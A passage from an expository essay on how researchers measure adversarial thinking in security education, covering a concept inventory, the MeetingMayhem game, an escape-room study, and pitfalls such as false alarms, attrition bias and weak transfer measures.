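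In one scenario, a customer named Mike O'Brien registers with an online shop, and the shop's logs immediately show a database error. The student has to say what this might mean. A good answer starts from the apostrophe in his name, which the site may be inserting directly into a database command, as in the login page described earlier. O'Brien has innocently exposed a flaw that an attacker could use. A student who has learned to associate errors with attacks might suspect him instead.

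The researchers wrote questions whose wrong answer choices were based on misconceptions from the interviews. Other experts reviewed the questions, and students at several colleges took the test. The researchers could then check statistically whether each question distinguished students who did well overall from those who did badly. If the best students often get a question wrong, it is probably ambiguous or tests something else.

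These checks give good reason to think that the inventory measures an understanding of basic concepts, but they do not show that a student with a high score will find more flaws in a real system. The student only has to recognise the right answer on the page, whereas the shop's engineer would have to think of the apostrophe unaided. A teacher could test this by giving the inventory to a class before the reference-monitor assignment and checking whether high scorers wrote monitors that survived more attacks.

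Some of the same researchers have worked on a game that needs much less technical knowledge. Olano, Oliva and Sherman describe MeetingMayhem, in which two players send each other messages to agree on a time and place to meet. A third player, the adversary, sees every message and can change or block it. The game is for teaching, but it would also make a useful test, because anyone can understand what success means. If students played the adversary better after a security course, it probably wouldn't be because they knew more about computers.

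### What is hard to measure

All four projects gave people tasks that plainly called for adversarial thinking or a search for flaws. They differ in how much else a teacher can learn from them.

| | Noticing flaws unasked | Lasting change | Transfer | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory lessons | Not tested | An aim of the lesson, not part of the reported result | Depends on how far the test resembled the lesson | Cybersecurity students |
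| Breadth-first search | Not tested | Not tested after the last day | Tested on new programs, but only for the same kind of work | Volunteers |
| Students at Brown | Only indirectly, through experiments nobody had requested | The researchers did not follow individual students | Very few answers mentioned earlier homework | A whole introductory class |
| Concept inventory | Not tested | Students could take it again later | Varied scenarios, all about security | Students at several colleges |

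Researchers can test whether students notice flaws unprompted by hiding a flaw in a task about something else, but they also have to count false alarms. Suppose a student reviews a design with ten flawed features and ten sound ones. Before a course, she reports five of the flawed features and two of the sound ones. Afterwards, she reports eight and six. If the researchers count only the flaws she finds, she has improved by 60 per cent. But the proportion of her reports that are correct has fallen from 71 per cent (five of seven) to 57 per cent (eight of 14). The course may have made her more suspicious without making her better at telling a flaw from a harmless oddity, which is part of what Schoenmakers and colleagues call investigating.

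Hamman wanted his game-theory lesson to make students permanently more strategic. To check whether it did, he would need to test them again months later, and many would not come back. Koning and Bullee studied a cybersecurity escape room for healthcare workers, with a control group of 29 and tests before and after the game. They measured awareness of security risks, which is easier to ask about than the security mindset. Of the 96 participants, 42 also took a delayed test.

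A delayed test can overstate a course's effect if the people who benefited most are more likely to return for it. Suppose a course permanently changes 48 of 96 people, and 30 of those 48 return for the later test but only 12 of the other 48 do. The researcher would find a lasting change in 30 of 42 people, or 71 per cent, when the true figure is 50 per cent. She could make this less likely by holding the later test in a compulsory class, and could check for it by comparing the first test scores of people who returned with the scores of people who didn't.

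The answers at Brown show how hard it is to measure transfer. In the last six tasks, only six of 138 sampled answers referred to earlier homework. Young and Krishnamurthi point out that this may understate how much students used what they had learned, because the instructions told them to be brief. One possible sign of transfer was that more students tried unusual characters when they examined how websites handle names than when they had tried to fool the plagiarism detector two assignments earlier, although such characters are rarer in names than in prose. However, the reading may have prompted this, since it listed false beliefs programmers hold about names.

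Finally, people who volunteer for a study of hacking probably enjoy looking for flaws already. Randomly assigning them to training or no training would give a fair comparison, but the result would apply only to people like them. Young and Krishnamurthi avoided this problem by using homework that the whole class had to do. Their forum task would be a poor test of a course, though, because 96 per cent of the sampled answers earned credit without any such training. Even an excellent course could raise that by only four percentage points, and a researcher who found no improvement might wrongly conclude that practice doesn't help. A better test would use a harder task, such as finding several independent flaws, or finding one in a system that the students had designed themselves.
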